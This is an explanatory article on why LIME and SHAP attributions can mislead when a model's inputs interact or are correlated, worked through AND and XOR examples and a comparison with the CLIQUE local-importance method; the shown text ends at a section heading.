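# How LIME and SHAP attributions can miss dependence between a model's inputs

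## How LIME and SHAP score the inputs of a model

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. For each prediction, they assign every input a number, called an attribution, that is meant to express how much the input contributed. If a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 30%, the attributions might include a large positive score for a missed payment last year and a small negative one for a steady income.

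The inputs of a model are its features, and the set of feature values behind the prediction is the instance (here, one applicant's data). LIME and SHAP both treat the model as a black box. They run it on made-up or recombined inputs and compute the scores only from its outputs. They therefore work on nearly any model, from a three-line rule to a neural network, but the scores depend on which inputs the method tries. Many of those inputs differ from the instance in several features at once, and some describe cases that could not exist.

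*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) with the example of a doctor who has to decide whether to believe a model's diagnosis of flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what she knows of medicine. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and it used a rule from game theory to choose the scores.

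People in finance now rely on these scores. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI in UK financial services*, a law firm's summary of the results, reports that 81% of respondents using AI had some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance (a general ranking of features) and Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank employees Cickovic and Serafino argue that SHAP, LIME and similar tools assume inputs are independent, which is rarely true of real data, and that the tools can give users in areas like credit scoring a false sense of understanding.

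### LIME on a table of data

LIME fits a simple, usually linear, model to the black box's outputs around an instance and reports the coefficients. The idea is that even a complicated curve looks straight over a small enough range. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the simple model to have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the black box near the instance, regardless of how the black box behaves elsewhere. They also noted that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

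Their paper dealt with text and images, where a perturbation deletes words or greys out patches. For tables, the software follows a different routine, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. With the default settings, the routine works as follows.

1. LIME cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the rows. Categorical features, including yes/no ones, need no cutting.
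2. It makes up 5,000 new inputs and draws every feature separately. For a numerical feature it picks one of the four bins at random and then a value inside it, from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. For a categorical feature it picks each category as often as the training data contain it.
3. It recodes each made-up input as a row of ones and zeros. The entry z_j is 1 if feature j falls in the same bin or category as the instance, and 0 otherwise.
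4. It runs the black box on every made-up input and gives each one a closeness weight, exp(−m / 2ν²), where m counts the features that fall outside the instance's bins and ν is the kernel width, a setting that controls how fast the weight drops.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression of the outputs on the ones and zeros. The coefficient of z_j is the score of feature j. (Strictly this is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients a little, but with 5,000 samples the shrinkage hardly shows.)

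LIME draws each input separately, so even a high correlation in the training set leaves "no trace" in the sampling, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. Loan amount and monthly repayment rise together in any real loan book, yet LIME will generate a £200,000 loan with a £40 monthly repayment. A combination that the data never or almost never contain is an off-data input, and the training data did little or nothing to determine the model's output for it.

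With its default settings, LIME is also less local than its name suggests. Its documentation gives a default kernel width of 0.75·√d for a table with d feature columns. At this width, the most distant input LIME can generate, one that falls outside the instance's bin in every feature, gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, regardless of d. An input that matches the instance's bin in every feature gets a weight of 1. With ten numerical columns, the weighting raises the share of the sample in which any given feature falls in the instance's bin from 25% to only about 27%. Users can choose a narrower kernel. They can also centre the draws of continuous features on the instance, but this option is off by default.

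Garreau and von Luxburg derived an explicit formula for LIME's coefficients in the case of many samples and no ridge penalty. Because the draws are independent, the score of feature j reduces to the weighted average output over the made-up inputs that share the instance's bin for j, minus the weighted average over those that do not. A feature that the model never uses therefore scores zero, apart from sampling noise, since the two averages are the same. For any other feature, both averages cover many different changes in the remaining features, so the score reflects the model's behaviour across all these inputs, with only slightly more weight on the ones near the instance.

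### Coalitions and the Shapley value

SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a joint profit fairly among the players who earned it. The players arrive one at a time, and each player's share is the change in profit when they arrive, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

In SHAP the features take the part of the players. A coalition S is a set of features held at the instance's values while the remaining features vary, and the value function v(S) is the model's average output under that arrangement. With no feature held, v(∅) is the average prediction. With all of them held, v is the prediction itself, f(x). For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

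φ_i = Σ over S of  |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over all coalitions that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in average output when i joins S. The fraction in front of it is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: those members can line up in |S|! ways, and the features that come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With two features there are only two coalitions to consider and each has weight 1/2. With three, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3.

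The full calculation needs v for every subset of the features, which is more than a million subsets for 20 features, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Kernel SHAP, one of the estimation methods, is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style weighted regression returns exactly the Shapley values if a specific set of weights replaces the closeness weights. These weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With four features, a coalition of one or three weighs 1/4 and a coalition of two weighs 1/8. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass through both. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb, and its coefficients do not in general have the properties that Shapley's rule guarantees.

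Two of those guarantees matter for nearly every reading of a SHAP chart. First, the scores of all the features add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, f(x) − v(∅). Second, a feature that never changes v, whichever coalition it joins, scores zero. This does not guarantee a zero score for a feature that the model f ignores, because such a feature may still change v, depending on how v is defined. Shapley's formula does not specify that definition.

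### Filling in the remaining features

Most models cannot run with half of their inputs missing. To compute v(S) one needs a rule for the features outside S, and two rules are by far the most common. Marginal SHAP draws the remaining features from the data without regard to the values held fixed:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E stands for an average, x_S for the instance's values on S, and X_rest for the randomly drawn remaining features. In practice one takes a row of the data, overwrites the features in S with the instance's values, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many rows. The features outside S come from the same row, so they keep their correlations with one another. Only the link between them and the held features is lost. (LIME's sampling is cruder and breaks every link.)

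Conditional SHAP draws the remaining features from their distribution given the values held fixed:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Conditional SHAP uses the average prediction over cases that agree with the instance on the inputs in S. Suppose an applicant has a £200,000 loan and S contains only the loan amount. Conditional SHAP uses the repayments of people who borrowed about £200,000, while marginal SHAP combines the £200,000 loan with, among others, the repayments of people who borrowed £2,000. Marginal Shapley values are also called "interventional" and conditional ones "observational" (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

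If the features are independent, the held values x_S carry no information about the other features, so their distribution given x_S equals their marginal distribution. The two rules therefore give the same v for every coalition, and hence the same scores.

When features are dependent, the rules can disagree, even about a feature that the model ignores. Suppose such a feature joins S. Under the marginal rule, v does not change, because the features that the model uses keep the same values and random draws as before. Under the conditional rule, v can change, because the added feature can carry information about the features that the model uses and so shift their distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that conditional SHAP can give part of the credit to a feature that the model ignores because it correlates with one that the model uses. People disagree about which value function is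 right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem that makes Shapley values unique leaves the choice of v open, so the theorem cannot settle the disagreement.

In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. They also offered feature independence as an optional assumption to simplify the computation, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Current software mostly uses this simplification. According to the documentation of SHAP's explainer for tree-based models, the default setting, "auto", uses the interventional (that is, marginal) version when the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise, it uses a path-dependent version, which replaces the background data with counts of the training examples that went down each branch of the trees. The "auto" setting was added in version 0.47.0 in March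 2025, and the newest version in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, of 28 May 2026. The same library's Independent masker, which hides features in tables, also averages over background data. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, likewise describes the marginal value function as the default in recent releases of the tree software. Other packages have different defaults; shapiq, for example, starts in path-dependent mode for trees. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore have computed different quantities.

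### A sum of two bits

As a small example, let the model be f = 2·x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The instance is (1, 0), so the prediction is 2. Because the bits are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP use the same values for v.

| Held at the instance's values | Still random | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | x1 and x2 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | x2 | 2.5 |
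| x2 = 0 | x1 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | nothing | 2 |

If x1 is added first, the average output goes from 1.5 to 2.5. If it is added second, the output goes from 1 to 2. Both changes are 1, so their average, the score of x1, is 1. For x2 the changes are 1 − 1.5 = −1/2 and 2 − 2.5 = −1/2, so its score is −1/2. The two scores sum to 1/2, which is the prediction, 2, minus the average prediction, 1.5. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value minus its average. This gives the same scores, 2·(1 − 1/2) = 1 and 1·(0 − 1/2) = −1/2.

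The minus sign means that x2 is 0 here, below its average of 1/2, and that this makes the prediction lower than it would be for a typical x2. The model's output still rises whenever x2 rises, though the sign is easy to misread as meaning the opposite.

With the bits entered as categorical features, LIME scores the same instance 2 for x1 and −1 for x2, apart from a tiny shrinkage from the ridge penalty. The output averages 2 higher when x1 = 1 than when x1 = 0, and 1 lower when x2 = 0 than when x2 = 1. The LIME scores are double the SHAP scores because LIME compares the instance's value with the alternative, while SHAP compares it with an average that already includes the instance's value half of the time. The two methods agree on the ranking and the signs, but their raw scores are on different scales, even for a model this simple.

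### Interaction, correlation and idle features

The word "dependence" has two distinct senses. The sum of two independent bits is an easy case because its inputs do not depend on each other in either sense.

Context dependence, or interaction, means that the effect of one input on the output depends on the value of another. For example, flipping a table lamp's switch changes the light only if the lamp is plugged in. Two binary inputs x1 and x2 interact in a model f if the difference f(1, x2) − f(0, x2) varies with x2. In 2·x1 + x2, the difference is 2 for both values of x2, so the inputs do not interact. Interaction is a property of the model, so one could establish it without seeing any data.

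Two inputs are statistically dependent when the value of one carries information about the value of the other. For example, someone who knows the amount of a loan can make a fair guess at the monthly repayment. Dependence is a property of the data and is unaffected by the model's formula. Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. The model 2·x1 + x2 has no interaction even if x1 and x2 are always equal. A lamp's plug and switch interact, because the lamp needs both to light, even if people plug it in and switch it on independently.

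Cickovic and Serafino tested the effect of correlation between features. They generated two tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with no interactions. On each table they fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times. Agreement was close to perfect when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative, a large drop given that the median absolute correlation was only about 0.20. However, the true weights describe how the data were generated, which is not necessarily what the fitted models compute.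 If a random forest had learned to use one feature in place of another correlated with it, even an explainer that described the forest perfectly would produce a "wrong" ranking. The experiment does not separate such cases from errors made by SHAP or LIME.

Switching from marginal to conditional SHAP can change the scores only if the features are statistically dependent. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same scores even when the features interact strongly, so any oddity in the marginal scores remains after the switch.

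Two kinds of feature that "do not matter" are similarly easy to confuse. An unused feature never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take, just as the colour of a lampshade never affects whether the bulb is on. A locally irrelevant feature cannot change the output while all the other features keep the instance's values, but it may be one of the model's most important inputs at other instances. For example, flipping the switch of an unplugged lamp has no effect, but it would if the lamp were plugged in. An unused feature is locally irrelevant at every instance.

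Marginal SHAP gives the lampshade's colour a score of exactly zero, and LIME gives it zero up to sampling noise. Conditional SHAP also gives it zero, unless the colour is correlated with the plug or the switch. None of the three methods guarantees a score of zero for the switch when the lamp is unplugged, because all of them can average over inputs in which the lamp is plugged in.

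## An AND gate, where one input can switch off the other

The lamp is an AND gate, f = x1 AND x2. It is lit (f = 1) when it is both switched on (x1 = 1) and plugged in (x2 = 1), and dark (f = 0) otherwise. The two inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the instance (1, 0), the lamp is switched on but unplugged. Flipping the switch would leave it dark, so x1 is locally irrelevant, but SHAP still gives x1 a positive score.

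| Held at the instance's values | Still random | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | x1 and x2 | 1/4 |
| x1 = 1 | x2 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 0 | x1 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | nothing | 0 |

If x1 comes first, the average output rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If it comes second, x2 is already fixed at 0, so the output stays at 0. The score of x1 is the average of these two changes, 1/4 and 0, which is 1/8. For x2 the changes are −1/4 and −1/2, which average to −3/8. The two scores sum to −1/4, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average output of 1/4, as they must.

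The whole 1/8 comes from adding x1 to the empty coalition. At that step x2 is still random, so half of the lamps in the average are plugged in, and the switch makes a difference in those lamps. Once x2 is fixed at its actual value, x1 contributes nothing.

The leftover credit depends on how common plugged-in lamps are. If x1 equals 1 with probability p1 and x2 equals 1 with probability p2, the score of x1 is ½·p2·(x1 − p1) when x2 = 0 and ½·(1 + p2)·(x1 − p1) when x2 = 1. The ratio of the first score to the second is p2/(1 + p2), which is a third for fair bits and rises towards a half as p2 approaches 1. The leftover credit is therefore largest when the blocking value, x2 = 0, is rare. For example, if a lender approves only applicants with a high income and no recent bankruptcy, and 98% of applicants have no recent bankruptcy, a high income gets 49% as much score for a bankrupt applicant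 as for anyone else, even though the lender will refuse the bankrupt applicant at any income.

Conditional SHAP gives the same 1/8 and −3/8, because the bits are independent. Correlation between the bits would change the scores but wouldn't remove the problem. If each bit equals 1 half of the time, but x2 = 1 with probability q whenever x1 = 1, then at (1, 0) marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of (1 − q)/4 and conditional SHAP gives it q/4. With q = 0.9, most switched-on lamps are plugged in, and the useless switch scores 0.025 under marginal SHAP and 0.225 under conditional SHAP. With q = 0.1, the two scores are reversed. Conditional SHAP gives the switch a score of zero only when q = 0, which means no lamp in the data lights.

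### LIME's answer depends on the kernel width

A simplified LIME with one adjustable number, r, shows the same effect. It gives each of the four inputs the weight r^m, where m is the number of bits that differ from the instance and r lies between 0 and 1, then fits a linear model by weighted least squares. As in the real software, z1 is 1 when x1 matches the instance, and z2 is 1 when x2 does.

| Input (x1, x2) | z1, z2 | Weight | Output |
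|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the instance | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | r | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0 | r | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | r² | 0 |

The weights multiply across the bits, so each slope is again a difference between two weighted averages. The average output is (1·0 + r·1)/(1 + r) = r/(1 + r) where x1 = 1 and 0 where x1 = 0, so the slope of x1 is r/(1 + r). By the same steps, the slope of x2 is −1/(1 + r).

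At r = 1, with every input weighted equally, the switch scores 1/2 and the plug −1/2, so they look equally important. At r = 0.1 the scores are 0.09 and −0.91. As r shrinks towards 0 they tend to 0 and −1, which is what someone looking at this particular lamp would expect. LIME can give the switch a score anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on a setting that most users never change.

LIME's default width for a table with two columns corresponds to r ≈ 0.64, so x1 scores 0.39. With ten columns, r is about 0.91 and x1 scores 0.48, even if the model ignores the eight extra columns. Those columns score zero, but they widen the kernel, which raises x1's score. If the lamp were plugged in, x1 would score 1/(1 + r), or 0.52 in the ten-column table. Sampling noise could easily hide the difference between 0.52, when the switch controls the lamp, and 0.48, when it doesn't.

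Garreau and von Luxburg derived the general version of this result for a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere, which is an AND over ranges of values. Suppose there are two features with p bins each, and the rectangle fills one bin of each. An instance that matches the rectangle's bin in the first feature but not the second gets a score of r/(1 + (p − 1)r) for the first feature. When p = 2, this is r/(1 + r), as before. They also trained a regression tree on a function with a single bump and explained points far from it. When a point lined up with the bump along one axis, the feature on that axis still got a large score, although the tree was completely flat around the point. LIME's closeness weight depends only on the number of mismatched bins, so it treats a bump at the far end of a feature's range as being as close as one in the neighbouring bin. They did not consider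 this behaviour desirable, but expected less of it in tables with many features, where such alignments are rarer.

A narrower kernel is the obvious remedy, but it leaves the regression with too few inputs that carry meaningful weight. With ten numerical columns and four bins each, about one made-up input in a million falls in the instance's bin in every column, and LIME draws 5,000. The ridge penalty, negligible at the default width, starts to matter when nearly all the inputs have tiny weights. In an experiment on a table of wines, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the coefficients vanished at very small widths, and that one coefficient changed sign as the width grew. They advised keeping the width large and found the default satisfactory. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), however, calls the same default too wide to be truly local.

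Both positions make sense in the AND example, since a wide kernel gives a stable answer about many lamps, while a narrow one gives an unstable answer about this lamp. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that choosing a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when the shape of the model's decision surface is unclear. The shape is usually unclear, since a user who already knew that the model was flat in x1 around the instance would have little need for LIME to show it.

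### CLIQUE changes one feature and leaves the rest alone

Examples like this led Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) to propose a different score, CLIQUE (Conditional Local Importance by QUantile Expectations), in *Model agnostic local variable importance for locally dependent relationships*. CLIQUE varies one feature, keeps all the others at the instance's values, and measures how much worse the model's prediction gets.

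The method starts with cross-validation: it splits the data into parts and trains several models, each on all parts but one. For row i it uses the model that did not see row i in training, here written f̂. Let y_i be the true label of the row and L a loss function, such as the absolute error. The importance of feature j for row i is

V_ij = (1/M) · Σ over m of L( f̂(x̃_i(j, m)), y_i )  −  L( f̂(x_i), y_i )

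where x̃_i(j, m) is row i with feature j set to the m-th of M replacement values. These values form a quantile grid, which means that they sit at evenly spaced quantiles of feature j and so cover its range in proportion to the data. Bladen and colleagues used M = 25.

A locally irrelevant feature scores zero. Suppose no value of feature j can change the output of f̂ while the other features stay as they are in row i. Then f̂(x̃_i(j, m)) = f̂(x_i) for every m, so all M losses equal L(f̂(x_i), y_i). Their average is therefore the same, and V_ij = 0. This holds for any loss, label and grid.

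This argument applies to f̂, though, so if a random forest has learned a small variation where the true rule is flat, the score will be slightly off zero. Conversely, a zero score means that none of the M replacement values changes the output if the prediction for row i is exactly right, because no replacement can then reduce the error. When the prediction is wrong, some replacements can reduce the error while others increase it, so a feature that matters could score zero because these changes cancel out.

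For the unplugged lamp, CLIQUE with absolute error and the grid {0, 1} gives the switch a score of 0. It gives the plug a score of 1/2, because one of the plug's two possible values changes the prediction from a correct "dark" to an incorrect "lit".

CLIQUE is closely related to SHAP. One coalition in the Shapley sum contains every feature except i. Adding i to it changes the value from the average output with only feature i random to the actual prediction. If the model outputs 0 or 1 and predicts the row correctly, and the grid matches the feature's distribution, the size of this change equals the CLIQUE score. CLIQUE uses only this comparison, while SHAP gives it a weight of 1/n in a model with n features and spreads the remaining weight over comparisons in which other features are also random.

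### The AND simulation

Bladen and colleagues tested the score on a continuous AND gate. They drew three independent features v1, v2 and v3, each uniform between −1 and 1, and set the label to 1 if both v1 and v2 exceeded −1/3, so v3 was noise. They trained a random forest on 400 rows, computed SHAP, LIME and CLIQUE values for v1, and checked whether the values dropped to zero where v2 was below its threshold.

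The scores for the true rule can be calculated exactly. Each of v1 and v2 exceeds −1/3 with probability 2/3, so the average output is 4/9. If v2 is below its threshold, v1 can contribute only when it joins before v2, which happens in half of the orderings. A v1 above the threshold then raises the average from 4/9 to 2/3, which gives a score of ½·(2/9) = 1/9. A v1 below the threshold lowers it from 4/9 to 0, which gives ½·(−4/9) = −2/9. The noise feature v3 never changes v, so it doesn't affect these scores.

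| v2 | v1 | SHAP score of v1 | CLIQUE score of v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1/3 | above −1/3 | +1/9 | 0 |
| below −1/3 | below −1/3 | −2/9 | 0 |
| above −1/3 | above −1/3 | +5/18 | 1/3 |
| above −1/3 | below −1/3 | −5/9 | 2/3 |

(The CLIQUE column assumes a model without errors and a very fine grid.)

The trained forest behaved much like this. CLIQUE gave v1 a score of practically zero when v2 was below the threshold and a clearly positive score when it was above. The SHAP values formed two separate trends, but the trend for low v2 was not at zero. In the exact calculation, it is at 40% of the trend for high v2. SHAP's nonzero scores thus follow from its definition, and a better forest or more data would not have removed them. LIME's values for v1 did not discernibly differ between the two regions.

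A second simulation, called Corners in the paper, is an AND gate whose two conditions are not equally likely. The label is 1 if v1 > 0 and |v2| > 1/4. Bladen and colleagues used boosted trees here and saw mostly the same result, with SHAP values showing only a little of the interaction. The exact scores suggest why the effect is stronger for one input than for the other. Where |v2| is below 1/4 and v1 cannot matter, v1 still scores ±3/16. Where v1 is negative and v2 cannot matter, v2 scores 1/16 or −3/16. The condition on v2 holds three times out of four, so v1 can usually change the label, and SHAP still gives it credit where it can't.

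In an appendix to the journal version of the work, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Bladen, Cutler and colleagues vary LIME's settings on the AND data. They tried kernel widths from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between data points. Smaller widths recovered the difference between the two regions more clearly, which matches the behaviour of r/(1 + r) as r falls. Fewer bins reduced the scatter modestly. Bladen and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing these settings on real data, where nobody knows the right pattern in advance. The AND simulation is therefore evidence against LIME's default settings, but much weaker evidence against LIME in general.

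The journal version also compares CLIQUE with a fourth method, ICI (individual conditional importance), and reports that ICI also often gave nonzero scores where an interacting input could not matter. This is odd, because the two methods should nearly agree on an AND gate. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) defined the local importance behind ICI as the average change in one row's error when the feature under study takes values from other rows and the rest of the row stays fixed. CLIQUE uses the same calculation, apart from the cross-validation and the quantile grid, so the two-line proof applies to ICI word for word. The disagreement suggests that the ICI values in the comparison came from some other calculation, or that the software assigned them to rows differently.

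### How stable the CLIQUE scores are

Bladen and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the choice of replacement values and the choice of loss. They ran a variant called CLIP, which takes its M replacement values from random permutations of the column instead of a quantile grid. On the AND data, CLIP showed the same zero region, but its nonzero scores scattered more, which supports using the quantile grid. In a regression simulation, they compared squared error with absolute error. Both recovered the pattern, but a few large residuals dominated the squared error, so the journal version uses absolute error throughout.

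The data came from survey sites in the Pacific Northwest, and the task was to predict whether a species of lichen was present. In a random forest, conifer age mattered more at sites with higher minimum temperatures. The average magnitude of its SHAP scores was 3.52 times as large there as at colder sites, and the corresponding CLIQUE ratio was 11.25. The journal version reports a similar pattern for boosted trees and for a new random forest. The direction is believable, because a lichen that struggles in the cold might not respond to the age of the trees around it until the site is warm enough. But nobody knows the true local importance of conifer age, so the larger ratio isn't evidence that CLIQUE is more accurate.

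Bladen and colleagues warn that cross-validation may make the scores sensitive to how the data are split, particularly in small or imbalanced datasets. It also means that CLIQUE runs only models similar to the final one that someone would deploy, never the final model itself. The method is now available as an R package, *CLIQUE* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2026), with version 1.0.0 published on 9 September 2026.

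### A lamp with both inputs off

CLIQUE does well at (1, 0). At (0, 0), with the lamp switched off and unplugged, it gives both inputs zero because changing either one alone leaves the lamp dark. Yet the lamp is dark only because of these two inputs, and changing both would light it.

| Instance | SHAP scores of x1, x2 | LIME, r = 0.64 | LIME, r near 0 | CLIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3/8, 3/8 | 0.61, 0.61 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
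| (1, 0) | 1/8, −3/8 | 0.39, −0.61 | 0, −1 | 0, 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | −1/8, −1/8 | −0.39, −0.39 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

LIME with a very narrow kernel has the same limitation, because it too uses only inputs one change away from the instance. SHAP gives each input −1/8, which is in a sense more informative, since either zero alone is enough to keep the lamp dark.

The case (0, 0) also shows that no method can both give zero to every locally irrelevant feature and keep SHAP's rule that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average. Both features are locally irrelevant at (0, 0), so their scores would add up to 0, but the prediction minus the average is −1/4. SHAP keeps the adding-up rule, so it gives nonzero scores to some locally irrelevant features. CLIQUE gives those features zero and drops the adding-up rule.

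CLIQUE also differs from SHAP by measuring what Casalicchio and colleagues call "feature importance", a feature's part in how well the model performs. SHAP measures "feature effect", a feature's part in the prediction. Only feature importance requires the true label, so a bank could compute SHAP scores for a new applicant today but would have to wait until it knew whether the applicant repaid to compute a CLIQUE score.

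The score also depends on whether the model was right. Suppose the lamp at (1, 0) is wrongly labelled "lit". The model's output of 0 now has an error of 1, and setting the plug to 1 removes it. The average error over the grid is 1/2, so the plug scores 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. With the correct label, the same model, instance and prediction gave a score of +1/2. The negative score is useful for finding mislabelled rows, but it does little to explain why the model predicted 0. On the other hand, using errors lets CLIQUE give one score per feature when there are many classes, such as the ten digits, where SHAP and LIME produce a separate set of scores for each class.

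CLIQUE does not account for statistical dependence between features. It sets feature j to values from the whole column, regardless of the row's other features. This is marginal replacement, applied to one feature at a time, rather than the conditional averaging of conditional SHAP. In the lichen data, minimum temperature and elevation have a correlation of −0.978. To score temperature, CLIQUE keeps a high mountain site's elevation but gives it the temperature of a warm valley. The journal version acknowledges that the grid creates off-data inputs in many settings. It also explains that "conditional" in the method's name refers to interactions, and that the scores do not estimate conditional distributions.

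### In defence of the 1/8

There is a good case for giving the switch a score of 1/8, even though the lamp is unplugged. Casalicchio and colleagues subtract the average prediction in their value function, which makes it easier to see that SHAP scores divide up the difference between this prediction and the average one. Someone who knows only that the lamp is a random draw expects an output of 1/4. On learning that the switch is on, they should expect 1/2, so the switch did raise the expected output. But the lamp had no power, so x2 gets a score of −3/8, which outweighs the switch's 1/8 and brings the total to −1/4.

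This justifies the score's positive sign better than its size. The expected output rose by 1/4, but the score is 1/8 because Shapley's formula averages over both orders, including the one in which the observer learns about the plug first and the switch then adds no information. No one has to have learned the facts in both orders. The formula averages over them to divide the total fairly between the inputs, and one can accept the argument about expectations without wanting a fair division. *Regional Explanations* (2026) raises a related objection, that averaging over all subsets tends to make a contribution less local.

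Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that disputes like this one usually come from different ideas of what makes a feature irrelevant. They distinguish how much a feature adds when all the others are available from how much it adds on average over coalitions. Their example is a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. X1 adds nothing to a forecast once X3 is known, but it helps when neither X2 nor X3 is known, so a Shapley score based on predictive accuracy gives it credit. The features in the chain are correlated, but the same gap appears in the AND gate, where they are independent, because interaction alone can make a feature useful to one coalition and useless to another.

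Raskutti and colleagues conclude that a method should be judged by the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect, and that methods should be benchmarked against each other only if they are known to target the same kind. The AND simulation does not meet that standard. By construction, CLIQUE gives zero below the threshold and SHAP gives 1/9 or −2/9, so the result was almost inevitable. The simulation does clearly show that SHAP scores are a poor guide to what would happen if one changed v1 and nothing else, which is how many people read them. A rejected applicant with a bankruptcy on file may see a positive bar next to their income and conclude that more income would help.

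"Cannot matter here" has more than one meaning. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature locally null if the model does not depend on it anywhere in some small neighbourhood of the instance. In a row of the AND data with v1 = 0.9 and v2 = 0.9, small changes in v1 do not change the output, so v1 is locally null. The same is true of almost every row, since the output changes only at the thresholds. CLIQUE, by contrast, varies v1 over its whole range and gives it 1/3. Its zero region in the simulation is therefore right only if the question is about large changes in a single input.

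Bladen and colleagues seem to have moved some way towards this view between the two versions. In 2024 they wrote that current methods typically fail to reflect such relationships accurately, that LIME fails to detect interactions, and that SHAP and LIME could leave locally unimportant variables "falsely characterized as important". In the 2026 version they say that CLIQUE can complement SHAP, LIME and ICI, limit their complaint about LIME to its default settings, and accept that the nonzero scores may reflect broader marginal effects. They still say that the dominant signal often biases the interactions in SHAP values, and they count fewer false positives among CLIQUE's advantages, although a nonzero SHAP score is a false positive only for readers who take it to describe the effect of changing that one input.

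## An XOR function, where two inputs matter only together

Many staircases have one light and two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top. Flipping either switch changes the light, but whether flipping it up turns the light on or off depends on the other switch. If the light is on when exactly one switch is up, the circuit computes XOR (short for "exclusive or"). The function f = x1 XOR x2 is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

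Changing either bit alone changes the output at all four inputs, so neither bit is ever locally irrelevant, unlike the switch of the unplugged lamp. The direction of the change depends on the other bit. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 turns the light on if x2 = 0 and off if x2 = 1.

If the bits are again independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the light is on in half of the cases with x1 = 1 and half of the cases with x1 = 0. x1 therefore has zero correlation with the output, and so does x2. An analyst who screened the inputs one at a time would discard both, although together they determine the output completely.

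The cancellation requires fair bits. If x2 were 1 in 90% of cases, the light would be on in only 10% of the cases with x1 = 1 and in 90% of those with x1 = 0, and x1 would look like a strong negative influence.

### LIME's scores shrink as the table gets wider

At (1, 0), the simplified LIME from the AND example weights each input by r^m, where m is the number of bits in which the input differs from (1, 0).

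| Input (x1, x2) | z1, z2 | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the instance | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | r | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0 | r | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | r² | 1 |

The weighted average output is 1/(1 + r) where x1 matches the instance and r/(1 + r) where it does not, so x1 scores (1 − r)/(1 + r) and, by symmetry, so does x2. These scores are slopes for matching the instance. The slope for the bit itself is the same for x1 but has the opposite sign for x2, because x2 is 0 here and changing it to 1 turns the light off. At an instance with output 0, both scores for matching are negative.

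With equal weights (r = 1), both scores are zero, and the best linear fit is the flat line at 1/2. As r shrinks towards 0, both scores approach 1, which correctly describes the effect of flipping one switch. At LIME's default width, both scores are 0.22 in a table with two columns, 0.044 with ten and 0.009 with fifty. The standard error from sampling 5,000 made-up inputs is about 0.014, so in the fifty-column table LIME could not distinguish the two bits that determine the output from columns that the model ignores. In the AND example, extra columns instead raised the score of a switch that did nothing.

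With numerical inputs, the default score in a two-column table drops from 0.22 to 0.08 if the model compares each number with its column's median and takes the XOR of the results. LIME divides each column into quarters, so it counts some values as different from the instance even though they are on the same side of the median and leave the output unchanged.

### SHAP gives each input a quarter

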